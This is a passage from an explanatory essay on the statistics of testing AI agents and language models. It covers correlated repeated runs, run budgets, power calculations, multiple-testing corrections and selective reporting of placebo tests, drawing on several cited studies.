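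The value 0.74 is the median correlation across 16 models in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026). Zhou, Wen and colleagues ran each model five times on each of 99 programming problems, with two different prompts, and the correlation ranged from 0.59 to 0.95. About 80% of the time, a model either solved a problem in all five runs or failed it in all five. For the median model, unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval by only 14%. Correlations can be as high when models classify text. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an item by the same model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

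Treating all the runs as independent can make the intervals too narrow or too wide. In the programming study, it made them about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for describing performance on the 99 problems tested. The lender's tester needs repeated runs on a single file if that applicant disputes a refusal, but more files if the lender wants to know how the agent treats applicants in general.

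When each case appears in both arms, r is the correlation between the differences between arms, as *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) explains. This may be much lower than the correlation between the decisions themselves. If a swap has the same effect on every case, the differences vary only by chance, r is zero, and a repeat is as useful as a new case. If the swap reverses some decisions and leaves others unchanged, r is high and the tester needs more cases.

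The number of runs can greatly affect the cost. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) measured how much agents' scores changed after models rewrote the software around them. Its 27 independent attempts gave it 80% power to detect an average change of about 6.5 points. Unlimited repeats would have lowered this only to 5.9 points under one assumption about the noise within each attempt, or to 2.1 points under another. By the same calculation, 126 attempts would have been enough to detect a change of about 3 points, but would have cost around $85,000.

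A small pilot can settle how to divide the budget. Zhou and colleagues recommend two or three runs per case, enough to estimate the correlation. They also derive the number of runs per case that gives the most precise average for a fixed budget. In terms of r, it is

m = √[((1 − r) / r) × (cost of a new case / cost of a run)]

If preparing a case costs the lender as much as 20 runs and r is 0.74, the best number of runs per case is about 2.7, so three would be sensible. The lender needs at least two anyway to measure the re-run rate.

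These formulas assume that runs on the same case don't otherwise influence each other. That assumption can fail if an agent works through many cases in one session. *CogArena* (2026), which gives agents psychological experiments to complete, reports that a web-browsing agent could still see its earlier actions and readily settled into repeating one policy. Starting a new session for every file avoids this.

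A tester can check the error bars by comparing two sets of runs with nothing changed between them. Kaplan (2026) did this in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* while measuring whether further training changes how models behave. Each of 40 model configurations answered the same questions twice. On questions about self-interest, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 comparisons, the number expected by chance. Kaplan had 30 questions, each with six paraphrases, and calculated the intervals by resampling whole questions, because answers to paraphrases of the same question are not independent.

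Kaplan also reports the smallest change that each comparison would detect with 80% power, which is 2.8 times the comparison's standard error. This was about 3 points for a model that gave the same kind of answer 95% of the time, but between 6.5 and 11 points for models whose answers varied more, so a tester can't borrow the figure from another study. Coglianese and Fang (2026) found the same in economics in *An Evaluation of Difference-in-Differences Methods Using Placebo Event Studies*. They ran more than 134,000 analyses of made-up events in randomly chosen American states. How far the estimates were from zero depended at least as much on the state as on which of 13 statistical methods they used.

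### Five seeds and one market

A trading study shows that a handful of runs can establish little. In *When Valid Signals Fail*, Yang (2026) had a language model turn daily news and company filings into numerical scores, then trained a separate program to trade shares using prices, those scores and economic indicators. Yang trained each version of the program five times, each with a different random seed. The study compared versions with and without inputs and had no placebo arm, but placebo tests face the same statistical problem.

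In the second half of 2025, the full version had an average Sharpe ratio of 1.04, against 0.81 for a version that used only prices. The difference was not significant (p = .49). Yang acknowledges that five seeds gave less than a 50% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 if the standard deviation was 0.4. If 0.4 is the standard deviation of the paired differences, the chance was about 25%.

The actual differences varied even more. Yang's test statistic implies a standard deviation of about 0.67, so the study had 80% power only for differences of at least 1.1, which is more than the Sharpe ratio of the price-only version. Detecting a difference of 0.3 would take about 40 seeds. The result is therefore no evidence that the news and economic data helped or that they were useless.

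The main problem is that every seed traded the same 21 shares over the same half-year, so more seeds would only repeat a single case. Forty seeds could show whether the extra data helped in that market, but finding out whether it helps in general would require testing other periods. Yang also concludes that the news scores hurt trading in the first half of 2025, when tariffs disrupted markets, and became useful again when markets calmed. But none of the differences in the first half was significant either, and showing that the effect had changed would require comparing the two periods directly.

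### Testing many models or documents

A tester who examines 12 models at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false positive if none of the models depends on the statement and the tests are independent. If the tester instead tests each of 20 documents in a file, the chance is 64% under the same conditions.

Holm's method keeps the chance of any false positive at 5%. With 12 tests, it compares the smallest p-value with .05/12, the next smallest with .05/11, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant, which may suit a tester who is screening documents for a closer look. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies either method to every comparison, so users can't correct only for the ones they choose to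 report.

To tell 40% from 50% with 80% power at Holm's strictest threshold for 12 models, the tester would need about 674 runs per arm, instead of the 385 needed without the correction.

Hartman and Hidalgo point out that correcting for multiple tests makes ordinary placebo tests easier to pass, because the correction makes significant results rarer and the researcher hopes to find none. In an equivalence test, the researcher needs a significant result to pass, so the correction makes passing harder, as it should. The same applies to an auditor who wants to show that an agent ignores each of 20 documents.

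### Results that go unreported

Selective reporting can undo all these precautions. *Selective Reporting of Placebo Tests in Top Economics Journals* (Dreber, Johannesson and Yang, 2023) covers placebo tests from 377 papers published in 11 leading journals between 2009 and 2021. It includes only tests where the researchers who ran them expected no effect and would treat a null result as support for their design.

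Even if all of those designs were sound, 5% of the tests should have been significant by chance, including 2.5% in the same direction as the paper's main result. The actual shares were 3.10% overall and 1.29% in the same direction (95% interval 0.86 to 1.73), so about half of the expected failures in that direction are missing. The true shortfall is probably larger, since some of the designs must have had real flaws. At least 98.9% of the papers concluded that their placebo tests supported their designs.

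Dreber and colleagues also compared effects rather than verdicts. Significant results in the opposite direction made up 1.82% of tests, which was not significantly below 2.5% (p = .09). They compared the two shares directly, found no significant difference (p = .22), and drew no strong conclusion about whether researchers hide only the results that embarrass them most.

The figures don't show who is responsible. Researchers may leave out failed tests or adjust them until they pass, but they may also abandon projects whose tests fail, and journals may reject the papers. Overly cautious standard errors would also make significant results rarer.

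Similar temptations arise in agent testing. A company selling a lending agent wants to find that its decisions depend on the evidence, and a critic may want to find that they don't. Either could try several donors, margins or sets of cases and report the most convenient result. Eggers and colleagues describe a subtler version, in which a researcher analyses several outcomes or populations and decides afterwards which analysis was the main one and which was the placebo.

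Preregistration makes these choices visible. Dreber and colleagues tried their method on a twelfth journal, published their plan, and then excluded that journal from their tests. The lender's tester could register the cases, the rule for choosing donors, the main statistic, the margin, and the treatment of unreadable output. The plan should also fix the number of runs. If there is no effect, a tester who checks the results at five equally spaced points and stops as soon as the p-value falls below .05 will still find one about 14% of the time.
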